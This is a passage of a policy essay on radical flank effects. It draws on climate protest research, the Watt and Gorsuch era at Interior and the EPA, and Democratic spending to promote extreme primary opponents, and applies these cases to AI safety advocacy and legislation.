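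Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, partly because 87% of respondents said they had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain of about 0.02 points for Friends of the Earth, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in its average rating. The protesters may not have caused even that gain, because people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both the motorway protests and the summit.

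Social Change Lab replies that if the summit explained the link, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been associated with more support for climate policy. That association was instead slightly negative, though not statistically significant. This is a reasonable defense of the radical flank effect, but the same result counts against the hope that the effect would help climate policy.

### Support for the cause

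*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, found that extreme protest usually backfires. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2022 experiments. The 2020 paper reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump, with 3,399 participants in total (Dolan, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, 2020). Tactics such as blocking highways and vandalizing property lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Even people who already sympathized with the movement became less supportive.

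The largest experiment on the subject found even less benefit from radical tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how 8,001 French citizens reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme actions. They did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

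Other researchers found that the public can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, had about 1,700 volunteers in Germany read about a climate protest. They disapproved more of the protesters' actions when the protest was a road blockade rather than a demonstration in a park, but their support for the protesters' demands barely changed. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment with 511 people in Britain in which extreme protests made people think less of the activists but increased their concern about climate change and willingness to act on it.

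Just Stop Oil's full three-year campaign also seems to have made little difference to the cause. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that only 16% of the British public viewed the group favorably, while 82% still called climate change an important issue. In a small survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its aims reasonably accurately.

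| Study | Participants | Effect on a moderate group | Effect on the cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | 1,116 and 1,656 Americans | Small gain from radical tactics, none from radical demands | No change |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 485 Britons | Gain | Not tested |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 Americans | No reliable gain overall | No change in sympathy |
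| Kane | 127 Americans | No reliable gain | Not tested |
| *They're going too far* | 1,407 Austrians | Gain only if the moderates distanced themselves | Not reported |
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 Britons | Very small gain | No gain |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 French citizens | No gain | Loss |
| *The activist's dilemma* | 3,399 across six experiments | Not tested | Loss in five of six |

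Most of these results are compatible, because a contrast with radicals mainly changes how people compare groups within a movement. The same blockade can make Friends of the Earth look sensible and Just Stop Oil look worse, while support for a carbon tax stays the same or falls. The main disagreement is over whether moderate groups gain at all. The French experiment, which had more participants than all the other experiments on this question combined, found that they don't.

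Timing and politics may explain part of that disagreement. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In months with more coverage of the radical group Last Generation, articles were more favorable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Reader comments were also more favorable in left-leaning outlets, but more hostile in right-leaning ones. The gains didn't show up over longer periods.

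A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen likewise found that radicals can either help or harm moderate groups, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. Many of the studies they reviewed found that radicals help moderates, but Chamberlain and Madsen thought harm was more likely when radicals use violence.

The outcome that matters for AI safety is whether a law passes, and nothing in the table shows radicals increasing support for a policy. Dasch and colleagues do cite one contrary study, which estimated that conservatives were more supportive of the main policy goals of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protesters if both peaceful and violent protests had taken place nearby.

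### AI safety's own radicals

AI safety's radical flank wants to stop the development of advanced AI altogether. PauseAI lobbies for a pause and holds lawful protests. StopAI wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made a similar demand in Congress with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

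No one seems to have tested experimentally whether these radicals help or hurt moderate safety proposals. Judging by the research on other movements, PauseAI and the Sanders-Casar bill probably have little effect on public support for a law requiring safety plans. Their tactics are conventional, and although their demands are radical, radical demands made no reliable difference in Simpson's experiments. StopAI's blockades are more like the tactics that did make moderates look more reasonable by contrast, but that effect requires the public to know about the radicals. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas the San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

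Radical demands might work better on legislators and lobbyists, who bargain. An AI company that takes the threat of a ban seriously may decide to publish safety plans and pay for audits to avoid one. In November, Casar made a smaller demand himself, calling a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That is still a ban, but it shows how a sweeping bill can make room for a narrower one.

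The Sanders-Casar bill can't have helped pass the state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, because all three passed before September 2026. Obernolte and Trahan had also introduced the FRONTIER Act two months earlier. PauseAI was active while legislators debated the state laws, but it was also active in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The next Congress will be a better test, since it may consider both a ban and a moderate federal bill.

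Opponents of regulation have tried to use the radicals to discredit the moderates. The "doomer cult" label that Johnston recorded, for example, lumps people who want an audit together with people who want a ban. The fake AI-critic accounts linked to Build American AI went further by posting violent memes, which falsely suggested that the safety movement had a violent flank.

British ministers did something similar with real protesters. Grant Shapps, then energy secretary, called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour also opposed new oil and gas licenses. The attack may have temporarily reduced support for the policy. In 2023 opinion moved against a ban on new licenses, mostly among Conservative voters, though Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security were more likely the cause. By February 2025 opinion had moved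 back, and Labour, by then in government, kept its ban.

The Conservative government also cited Just Stop Oil to justify stricter protest laws, which did more lasting harm by restricting protest. AI activists could likewise provoke tighter limits on protest, even if voters still supported safety rules.

So far, there is more evidence that opponents use the radicals to dismiss moderate safety proposals than that the radicals make those proposals easier to pass. The Austrian experiment suggests that moderates can improve their position by openly rejecting the radicals' tactics. They can honestly reject blockades, but rejecting the demand for a pause is harder. Some supporters of mandatory safety plans think a pause would be better, and they would have to hide that view to benefit from the contrast.

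### Lermen's "reasonable moderate effect"

Simon Lermen worries that moderates can push better ideas out of the debate. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, he describes a reverse radical flank effect, in which someone who wants to move a position out of the Overton window can make it look extreme by introducing a new one in the middle.

He illustrates this with explorers in a cave where stones have started to fall. The reckless ones want to go deeper because the greatest riches are there. Others want to leave at once, because the cave could collapse and nobody has a plan for mining the riches. The moderates suggest helmets and a slower descent, and tell everyone not to let the "cave doomers" distract them. Then a big rock falls. It might have been a good reason to turn back, but the moderates persuade the reckless explorers to put on helmets.

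In AI policy, the equivalent of the helmet would be something like a published safety plan. On this view, a frightening accident that could have led to a pause might instead lead to an incident-reporting law, and politicians would consider the problem solved.

Lermen offers the story without data, but the fracking experiment gives his idea some support. Participants rated an identically described violent group at 1.91 out of 7 when it appeared beside a peaceful group and at 2.70 when it appeared beside another violent one. They also thought it was more extreme when it appeared beside the peaceful group. The catering experiment found no reliable difference of this kind. Both experiments concerned violence, so they can't show that a moderate bill makes a peaceful demand for a pause look extreme.

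The cave analogy also depends on leaving being possible. Lermen's moderates say that coordination is impossible because the cave will still collapse if a single person keeps digging. If they are right, refusing the helmets would only lead to more injuries, but if they are wrong, everyone may lose the chance to get out because of the helmets. People who disagree about whether governments could enforce a pause will therefore disagree about whether moderate safety proposals are progress or a distraction.

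Accelerationists can use the same method against moderate safety proposals. Cruz and Blackburn's five-year moratorium looked like a compromise because the House had passed a ten-year one. If Leading the Future's recent talk of guardrails similarly convinces politicians that its position is the middle one, Illinois's requirement for outside audits could look extreme.

### Extreme opponents

Accelerationists are also a radical flank, but on the side that favors fast AI development. If the research on radical flanks applies to them, they help the moderates on that side, as Andreessen's manifesto may have helped Altman.

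The part of the effect that depends on shared identity probably doesn't extend to safety advocates. Someone who cares about animals but hates harassment can leave a violent animal rights group for a peaceful one without giving up the cause. Likewise, someone who likes technology but is embarrassed by Andreessen can support Altman instead. To join the safety advocates who want outside audits, that person would have to change their mind about AI, and being embarrassed by an ally doesn't necessarily lead to that.

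Guilt by association isn't a risk for AI safety groups either, which helps the argument that accelerationism discredits itself. A violent climate activist can damage Friends of the Earth because people may think they belong together, but nobody will blame a safety group for a demand to abolish safety rules. Any blame would fall on politicians and companies that accept accelerationists' support.

Contrast might carry over to AI accelerationism, but it could help or hurt AI safety depending on what people compare. An accelerationist who equates slowing AI with murder makes the sponsor of an audit bill sound sensible if people compare how reasonable each side sounds. But if they compare how much regulation each side wants, the same bill could look stricter.

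Feinberg told Dolan that extreme anti-Trump protests made people dislike the movement and made them more willing to support Trump. This result from research on extreme protest is closer to the discrediting argument than anything in the radical flank studies, because the extremists in that experiment helped their opponent. Across their studies, the researchers tested extreme behavior that included inflammatory rhetoric, which accelerationists use, and blocking traffic and vandalism, which accelerationists generally don't.

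However, the protesters explicitly opposed Trump, so supporting him was an obvious way to reject them. Someone disgusted by an accelerationist has no equally obvious way to reject accelerationism, and may never have heard of a bill that requires audits.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply. They could randomly assign people to see the Andreessen quotation from the Institute for Family Studies survey, the Altman one, or neither. They could then ask everyone about the same audit bill, which the survey did not do. They would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and his colleagues found.

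## James Watt, Anne Gorsuch and the environmental movement, 1981 to 1984

The fight over AI policy is unfinished, but a similar one over the American environment ended four decades ago. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed two people who wanted fewer environmental rules. James Watt became Secretary of the Interior, in charge of most federal land and offshore oil. Anne Gorsuch became head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces laws on air, water and toxic waste. Both became notorious and resigned under pressure in 1983.

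Some environmentalists came to see Watt as an asset. When he began attacking their movement again in 1991, in newspaper columns and speeches, Susan Merrow, president of the Sierra Club, hoped he would keep it up. The Sierra Club, one of the country's main environmental groups, had already lived through a test of the discrediting argument, and Merrow was now making that argument herself. She said that "the more outrageous he gets, the more people we'll rally around", according to the Los Angeles Times' *James Watt Is Back in the Saddle Attacking Environmental Causes* (1991).

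### What Watt and Gorsuch wanted

Watt, a lawyer from Wyoming, thought people should use land rather than preserve it for its own sake, and he summed up the environmental movement as "preservation vs. people". He offered oil and gas companies virtually the entire US coastline, about a billion acres. He held the largest coal lease sale in history, covering 1.1 billion tons in Montana and Wyoming. The Senate had confirmed him by 83 votes to 12 when his positions were already well documented, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nomination of James Watt to be Secretary of Interior* (1981).

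Gorsuch had been a conservative state legislator in Colorado. Mother Jones (2018) reports that she relaxed clean air standards weeks after taking over the EPA and later claimed to have shrunk the manual of clean water rules from six inches thick to half an inch. Her chief enforcement officer had been a lawyer at General Motors. According to a hostile account in Common Dreams (2022), she told a small oil refiner that it made no sense to enforce the existing limits on lead in gasoline. She then spoke to a Senate aide, who told the refiner's representatives that Gorsuch couldn't tell them to break the law but hoped they had gotten the point.

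According to The New Republic, Gorsuch thought the EPA was "bean counting" when it judged itself by how many enforcement actions it took instead of what they achieved, and she said it could do more with less.

### Members, money and signatures

The Sierra Club's membership rose 36% in the year to September 1981, from 181,773 to 246,317, according to the financial report in its magazine, Sierra (1982). Revenue rose by about a quarter, to $12.2 million, and the club paid off $500,000 it owed its bank. The Los Angeles Times reported that membership had doubled by the time Watt left.

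Watt didn't cause all of that first year's growth, which includes almost four months before he took office. Some people may have joined because of Reagan's election. The groups were also recruiting hard. In *Congress in 1981*, McChesney (1982) wrote of "record membership drives", so the growth depended on the groups' recruiting as well as on the alarm Watt caused.

Other groups' figures are less precise. UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues* reproduces a table from Kirkpatrick Sale's history of the movement:

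| Group | 1970 | 1980 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 113,000 | 165,000 | 650,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 54,000 | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| Audubon Society | 81,500 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Izaak Walton League | 53,600 | 52,000 | 50,000 |

The Wilderness Society, which campaigns about the federal land that Watt controlled, shrank slightly in the 1970s and then grew sevenfold. But Watt was in office for less than three of the eleven years between the last two columns, and the Izaak Walton League, an older conservation group, did not grow. The Audubon Society had grown much faster in the 1970s, before Watt took office.

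The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16* offers better evidence that Watt himself mattered. It says that his opposition to conservation raised many groups' membership by as much as 90%, and that the national organizations came under some strain after he left and struggled to keep their new members. The Sierra Club's accounts also suggest that a surge in members may add little to a group's policy work. The club took in an extra $2.46 million during that first year, but increased its spending on studying and influencing public policy by only $127,000, and on information and education by about $428,000.

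The club's best-known response was a petition for Watt's removal. In June 1981 the club was aiming for a million signatures, and a student organizer in Oregon said the petition would not remove Watt by itself but would show Congress and the president that "a lot of people don't like what's been going on" (Oregon Daily Emerald's *Students join in anti-Watt drive* (1981)). The club collected more than a million that year. Twenty-two western congressmen answered with a letter praising Watt's policies as prudent and blaming "extreme environmental groups", according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Congressmen Support Mr. Watt*. Watt kept his job for two more years.

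Congress did notice the public mood. McChesney reports that polls and constituents' mail showed a groundswell for keeping current environmental standards.

### Two resignations

In the fall of 1982 a House committee asked Gorsuch's EPA for documents about hazardous waste dumps and its handling of Superfund, the federal program for cleaning them up. The White House ordered her to withhold them, claiming executive privilege, and the House held her in contempt of Congress. She resigned in March 1983, before Watt did. About 20 officials left in the same scandal, including Rita Lavelle, who had run the waste program and was later convicted of perjury. A New York Times editorial that year described the agency as "reeking of cynicism, mismanagement and decay", according to The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges*.

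Reagan replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first administrator and had resigned from Richard Nixon's Justice Department rather than fire the Watergate prosecutor. He was about as reassuring a choice as a Republican president could have made. His appointment was environmentalists' quickest gain from her disgrace, and it needed no legislation.

Watt left office in October 1983. He had already drawn ridicule for banning the Beach Boys from playing on the National Mall when he joked that a group advising him on coal leasing consisted of "a black, a woman, two Jews and a cripple". He later said that critics "wouldn't get off my case" about the remark. High Country News, a newspaper covering the American West, wrote that his exit had "denied the fruits of victory" to the people who beat him.

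The scandals did Reagan himself no lasting damage. He won 49 states in November 1984.

### The hazardous waste law of 1984

Two days after that election, Reagan signed the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which rewrote a 1976 law on handling dangerous waste. In *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, Mugdan and Adler, two EPA lawyers writing in a private capacity, observe that the amendments read more like an agency's regulations than an act of Congress. Congress usually sets broad goals and leaves the technical details to the EPA, but this time it required new landfills to have at least two liners, a system for collecting contaminated liquid, and groundwater monitoring. Many of the provisions took effect without any action by the agency.

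The most unusual provision was the "hammer". Congress gave the EPA deadlines of 24 to 66 months to decide whether each type of hazardous waste could safely go into the ground. If the agency missed a deadline, the law would in most cases ban that waste from land disposal. Companies had previously gained whenever the EPA was slow, but now a company that wanted to keep burying its waste needed the agency to decide on time.

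Congress also extended the rules to smaller businesses. The EPA had exempted anyone producing less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, and estimated that this let 1% of the waste escape control. A congressional research office thought the figure could be as high as 10%. The new law lowered the threshold to 100 kilograms.

Mugdan and Adler think the "most obvious, and probably correct" explanation for all this detail is that Congress had come to see the EPA between 1980 and 1983 as unwilling or unable to do its job. This makes the amendments the strongest known example of reckless officials causing a stricter law. The two lawyers admit that the complexity of hazardous waste and the public's fear of it might be enough to explain the law's form. The public had that fear before Gorsuch arrived, and Congress had already created Superfund in 1980.

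Congress had also been tightening its control over agencies for years. Lazarus (1991), in *The Neglected Question of Congressional Oversight of EPA*, cites figures showing that committees spent 187 days on oversight of the executive branch in 1971 and 587 in 1983. He describes a long-running pattern in which the EPA missed its targets and Congress responded with more prescriptive laws. Gorsuch probably sped up a change that was already under way.

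Distrust also led to some clumsy drafting. Mugdan and Adler point out that the liner rules exempted land that already held waste, so a company could avoid them by spreading its waste over as much ground as possible before May 1985. Companies that used the more careful method of filling one small section at a time were at a disadvantage. Some small businesses could now store waste for six or nine months instead of about four. The Hoover Institution, a conservative research center, later cited an EPA estimate that complying with hazardous waste rules would cost $32 billion in 2000, about a fifth of the cost of all US pollution control laws.

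These flaws give some support to Leicht's fear of laws written in a backlash. Even so, Congress had worked on the bill for two years, and legislators liked the approach enough to repeat it. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, also found specific timetables in the Superfund and drinking water laws that the next Congress passed, though it described the evidence on whether they were improvements as mixed.

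### What the country lost in the meantime

The EPA lost 21% of its budget and 26% of its staff in Reagan's first two years, according to *EPA Under Siege* (2023) by EDGI, a research network that monitors federal environmental policy. The Rockefeller Institute of Government calculates that the operating budget fell by 27% between 1980 and 1983. But according to an article on the website of the radio station AM 590 The Answer, Congress limited the staff cut to 10% when Reagan wanted 17.3%. The figures probably cover different periods and types of job.

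Marketplace (2017) reports that enforcement cases "plummeted" and that employees came to believe working on one would be a black mark on their records. The cuts took years to reverse. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Waste Curbs Faulted* reports that a decade after Congress first told the EPA to control hazardous waste, federal auditors found only limited progress, which the agency blamed on a lack of resources. Congress had thus given much new work to an agency still short of money.

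New laws stalled too. Mugdan and Adler call the 1984 amendments the only major environmental legislation of Reagan's first four years, and describe the gap in such legislation as the longest since 1969. Ruckelshaus could repair the agency's management, but he could not undo this delay.

Watt tripled the area of public land leased for onshore oil and gas. Sierra (1983) reported that he had removed 800,000 acres from a review of possible wilderness areas, and that the Forest Service, which was outside his department, had scrapped a separate plan affecting millions of acres.

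Watt's defenders judge his record more favorably. According to a file in the Reagan Library, the law required him to develop resources as well as protect them, and he testified that he had to give the two duties equal priority. He spent $1 billion repairing national parks, and the wilderness system grew by 1.8 million acres during his term. The University of Colorado's *James Watt* (2004) credits him with calming the Sagebrush Rebellion, a campaign in western states against federal control of land. He told its leaders that they didn't need a massive transfer of federal land because he would be a good neighbor. He also joined environmental groups in supporting a bill to end federal subsidies for building on undeveloped barrier islands.

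### Their manner or their policies?

The story of Watt and Gorsuch supports the discrediting argument if their crude style caused the backlash. But the backlash may have been a response to their policies, in which case polite officials with the same program would have provoked it too.

The order of events suggests that the backlash was mainly about policy. The petition, the Sierra Club's first surge and the first fights in Congress over drilling in wilderness all came in 1981, while the remarks that ended Watt's career came in 1983. He had been unsettling people since his first weeks, though, when he brought up the Second Coming of Christ while discussing his duties. Merrow, looking back, complained about logging, strip mining and traffic in Yosemite Valley as well as Watt's "philosophy of exploitation". Gorsuch lost her job over toxic waste and documents that the White House had ordered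 withheld.

Style seems to have mattered more for recruitment. Environmental groups found it harder to keep members under Watt's quieter successors. Watt's style also gave Reagan a convenient way to end the controversy, since a president can dismiss an official for a cruel joke without changing the official's policies.

EDGI lists an executive order by Reagan that required agencies to justify new rules with cost-benefit analysis, which White House budget officials would review. Few voters ever heard of the order, but it lasted longer than any other part of the program. Later presidents of both parties kept a version of it. Notoriety helped environmentalists defeat measures that the public could picture, such as oil rigs in a wilderness, but it was little use against a change in procedure.

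### Why the anger changed policy

Environmentalists could turn public anger into results because they already had laws to enforce. When Watt tried to open wilderness near Glacier National Park to drilling, a House committee used an existing land law to order 1.5 million acres withdrawn from leasing. The Sierra Club sued over his wilderness deletions. In a legal history of his leasing program, Coggins and Nagel cite suits by Massachusetts and a local government in Alaska. By contrast, no federal law required AI developers to publish safety plans when accelerationists took office in 2025.

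The environmental movement also had experienced organizations. In March 1982 ten groups, including the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, jointly published Friends of the Earth's *Indictment* (1982), which listed complaints against the administration on issues from clean air to coal leasing. Groups like these had the staff to testify, sue and recruit while Watt was still in the news.

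Democrats controlled the House throughout Reagan's presidency, so they could hold hearings and demand documents. A Republican House might never have asked Gorsuch for the Superfund files. Even with a Democratic House, McChesney notes, Congress approved an EPA budget for 1982 that barely exceeded the administration's request, despite the polls, the mail and many members' stated worries.

Finally, much of the damage was reversible. Ruckelshaus could rehire inspectors, and Congress could restore a budget. Leases were harder to undo because they gave companies legal rights. According to Coggins and Nagel, a federal appeals court had held in 1975 that the government could violate the Constitution just by taking too long to let an offshore leaseholder produce oil. Pollution could be even harder to reverse, since chemicals that seeped into groundwater while the EPA neglected enforcement stayed there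 after Gorsuch left.

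## Helping extreme opponents win nominations

In 2022 Democrats paid for advertising that helped far-right Republicans win nominations, because they expected these candidates to be easier to beat in November. Environmentalists, by contrast, did not choose James Watt as their opponent. The Democrats' strategy relied on the amplifying version of the discrediting argument, which holds that giving an extremist a larger audience leads more people to vote against him.

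In 2012 Senator Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, promoted the far-right congressman Todd Akin so that she could run against him, and she won. HuffPost reports that both parties have often tried to influence each other's primaries since then, but that Democrats spent far more on it in 2022.

### Attack ads that help their target

After Donald Trump endorsed Dan Cox for governor of Maryland, the Democratic Governors Association ran ads calling Cox "too close to Trump, too conservative for Maryland", according to The Dispatch. The ads were worded as criticism, but that description appeals to many Republican primary voters. Other ads attacked the rival whom Democrats feared more. In Colorado's Senate primary, a Democratic group criticized the businessman Joe O'Dea for supporting parts of President Biden's agenda.

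Linskey's Washington Post analysis, *Dems spend tens of million$ amplifying 'far-right' candidates in 9 states* (2022), counted nearly $19 million of this spending in eight states, and about $53 million with Illinois included. Democrats intervened directly in at least 13 primaries. In at least seven races they spent more than the candidate they were helping, and in Colorado they spent at least 30 times as much.

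Six of the 13 candidates won their nominations, and all six lost in November. The table combines Linskey's figures with results from Montana Public Radio's *The Democrats' strategy of boosting far-right candidates seems to have worked* (2022).

| Race | Republican whom Democrats helped | Democratic spending in the primary | Winner in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois governor | Darren Bailey | $34.5 million | J.B. Pritzker |
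| New Hampshire Senate | Don Bolduc | $3.2 million | Maggie Hassan |
| Maryland governor | Dan Cox | $1.7 million | Wes Moore |
| Pennsylvania governor | Doug Mastriano | $840,000 | Josh Shapiro |
| New Hampshire 2nd District | Bob Burns | About $100,000 | Annie Kuster |
| Michigan House seat | John Gibbs | Ads by the party's House campaign committee | Hillary Scholten |

Democrats spent more than $12 million on the seven who lost their primaries. Arizona's Democratic Party also helped Kari Lake, the Republican nominee for governor, who is not among the 13. It sent an email thanking her main rival for past donations to Democrats. Lake lost a very close race.

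### Would moderates have lost too?

All six candidates lost, but the ads may not have changed much. Bolduc already led his more moderate rival in the polls, and Cox already had Trump's endorsement. Pritzker and Moore won easily and might have beaten moderates as well. Malzahn and Hall estimate that in 2022 Republicans who denied the result of the 2020 election ran about 3.2 percentage points behind other Republicans, a gap that can decide a close election but not an easy win.

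Michigan was the clearest gain because Democrats flipped a Republican seat. But the plan also removed the incumbent, Peter Meijer, who had voted to impeach Trump and was one of the few Republicans to side with Democrats on the issue they called most important. An AI safety group that helped an accelerationist win a Republican primary could likewise unseat a Republican who supports outside audits.

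In Nevada, a Democratic group gave $685,000 to an organization run by a Republican, Truman Fleming, to influence the primary for governor. Its preferred candidate lost to Joe Lombardo, who later became governor. Fleming spent the remaining money on other races, including that of Jim Marchant, an election denier running for secretary of state, the office that oversees Nevada's elections. Marchant won the nomination but lost in November. The Democratic group said it had never intended to help him.

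### Objections from Democrats

Tim Roemer, a former Democratic congressman, organized a letter of protest from former lawmakers in his party. He argued that even a nominee who loses gets another three or four months to tell voters that elections are rigged. That damage would happen during the campaign, so the November results don't rebut his objection. Richard Gephardt, who had led the House Democrats, said the party was "playing with fire" and that no one should help a candidate who had given up on elections. Representative Andy Levin of Michigan called the ads for Gibbs "morally wrong and tactically off-base".

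Critics also accused Democrats of hypocrisy, because Biden was asking voters to put democracy ahead of party while Democratic groups paid to promote candidates who denied that he had won. CNN (2022) thought the charge worth debating, but said it was "beyond debate" that the meddling had been effective.

Sean Patrick Maloney, who ran the party's House campaign committee, defended the Michigan ads by saying that a Democrat was now more likely to win the seat. Marshall Cohen of the Democratic Governors Association said his group had only started the general election early. Cohen's description fits an ad that tells voters about a candidate's real views, but not ads that attacked only the moderate.

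Some critics did not change their minds after the election. Mother Jones' *Funding Fringe Candidates in Republican Primaries Is Still a Terrible Idea* (2022) accepted that the plan seemed to have worked but still called it dangerous.

Voters dislike the tactic when they find out about it, even when their own side uses it. In seven studies with 7,000 participants, described by Columbia Business School, Mohamed Hussein, Christian Wheeler and Courtney Lee found that people who learned their own party's candidate had run ads to boost an extreme opponent were less willing to vote for the candidate or donate, partly because they thought worse of the candidate's character. Some also lost faith in elections. Hussein suggests that campaigns can avoid the backlash by leaving the ads to outside groups. An AI safety organization that ran such ads would be the outside group, so the backlash might damage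 its reputation instead of the candidate's.

### The "pied piper" memo

Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign had considered a related idea in a 2015 memo, which WikiLeaks later published among emails taken from John Podesta, the campaign's chairman. Reason's *Democrats Were Worried About Rand Paul, Leaked Email Reveals* says the memo was addressed to the Democratic National Committee and dated April 7, about two months before Trump entered the race. The memo proposed that Democrats elevate "Pied Piper" candidates into "leaders of the pack" instead of marginalizing them, and named Trump, Ted Cruz and Ben Carson as examples.

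The memo's stated purpose was broader than making Trump the nominee, though it is often remembered as a plan to do that. It is reproduced in Wall Street on Parade's *Exhibit 1 in Class Action Lawsuit Against DNC and Debbie Wasserman Schultz* (2016), and proposes using lesser-known candidates as a "cudgel" to push the established ones further to the right. The campaign wanted the Republican field to damage itself, as it thought had happened to Mitt Romney in 2012. Whoever won the nomination would then have taken positions that hurt him in the general election.

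No public record seems to show how far the campaign or the party carried this out. Trump was already famous, and news organizations had their own reasons to cover him, so the memo is poor evidence that Democrats made him the nominee. It is better evidence that experienced strategists can badly misjudge which opponents are unelectable, since they listed Trump, who went on to win the presidency, as a candidate worth promoting.

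### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

A list of famous races cannot show whether extremism loses a party votes, because extremists may win nominations in places where their party was going to lose anyway. In *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), the political scientist Andrew Hall tried to get around this problem by studying close US House primaries from 1980 to 2010 in which a relatively moderate candidate faced a much more extreme one. He estimated each candidate's ideology from which other politicians the candidate's donors supported.

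Luck largely decides very close primaries, so districts where the extremist barely won should resemble districts where the extremist barely lost. Any sudden difference between their November results should then come from the choice of nominee. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Hall found that nominating the extremist reduced the party's share of the general election vote by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. The party was still less likely to hold the seat eight years later, since incumbents are hard to remove.

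Hall also found that in competitive districts, nominating a more extreme Republican led on average to more liberal votes in the next Congress, because a Democrat was more likely to win the seat. This is the best evidence in any of the cases that an extreme opponent can help the other side get the policies it wants. But in districts that were safe for the extremist's party, he found almost no electoral penalty and no such shift in votes. Voters who dislike an extreme nominee can also vote for the other candidate, while people put off by an accelerationist's statement have no such option.

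### Swing voters or turnout?

Extreme nominees could lose because moderate voters switch parties or because more of the other party's supporters turn out. In a 2018 study of House elections from 2006 to 2014, Hall and Daniel Thompson concluded that turnout mattered most, and that extreme nominees energized the other party's voters more than their own.

They later withdrew their confidence in that result. Another political scientist, Adam Bonica, had pointed out a problem, which Hall and Thompson (2025) confirmed in *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'*. In districts where extremists narrowly won the nomination, their party's presidential candidate had previously done about 6 to 12 points worse than in districts where extremists narrowly lost it. The two groups of districts therefore already differed before the nominations, by about as much as the effect the 2018 study reported. Hall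 and Thompson wrote that the study's evidence "should not be relied on", and that the data could not settle the question about turnout.

They found no similar problem in elections before 2006. When they adjusted for presidential results in a larger set of House primaries from 1980 to 2012, the penalty for nominating an extremist was 4 to 5 points. That is at most about half of Hall's original estimate, though the two estimates come from different sets of primaries.

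### Has the penalty shrunk?

Several studies suggest that voters punish extremists less than they used to. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews three of them. In state legislative elections between 2000 and 2022, a party lost 2 to 5 points when it narrowly nominated a more extreme candidate, and the general advantage of being moderate was half as large in 2020 as in 2000. In US House elections, the advantage had become indistinguishable from zero by 2010–2016. Incumbents still gained from moderation, perhaps because voters know more about them, but challengers gained less and less.

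The third study used surveys of more than 250,000 people. Voters were more likely to turn out for their own party's candidate if they saw that candidate as more extreme. An extreme opponent also motivated them, but less. If that is right, a party that helps an extremist win the other party's nomination may raise turnout among that party's voters as well as its own.

Bonica, Kasey Rhee and Nico Studen estimated a similarly modest effect in *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion* (2025). They compared how the same precincts voted in different contests on the same ballot between 2016 and 2022, which holds turnout fixed. When the midpoint between two candidates moved by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the more extreme side lost 0.6 points.

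Some dispute that moderation matters so little. *Are Moderates More Electable?* (Split Ticket, 2025) says that Bonica's conclusion contradicts everything in Split Ticket's models of congressional elections. A contributor to Boston Review adds that one or two points would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2016 and 2024. But a small penalty for extremism can decide an election only if the race is close, so a party that relies on it could also lose to the extremist.

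### When the extremist wins

In Ohio in 2024, a super PAC aligned with Senate Democrats spent some $2.7 million on ads calling Bernie Moreno "too conservative for Ohio", according to MPR News (2024). The ads were meant to help Moreno, whom Trump had endorsed, win the Republican Senate primary. He won it and then defeated the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown. Moreno might have won the primary without the ads, and another Republican might also have beaten Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry was trying to unseat.

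An extremist who wins can also change what people are willing to say. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin tested this in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Two weeks before the 2016 election, they recruited people online in eight heavily Republican states and told half of them that Trump was certain to win their state. They then offered everyone a small bonus for letting the researchers donate a dollar to an anti-immigration group. Some participants expected their choice to stay anonymous, while others were told that a member of the research team might contact them about it.

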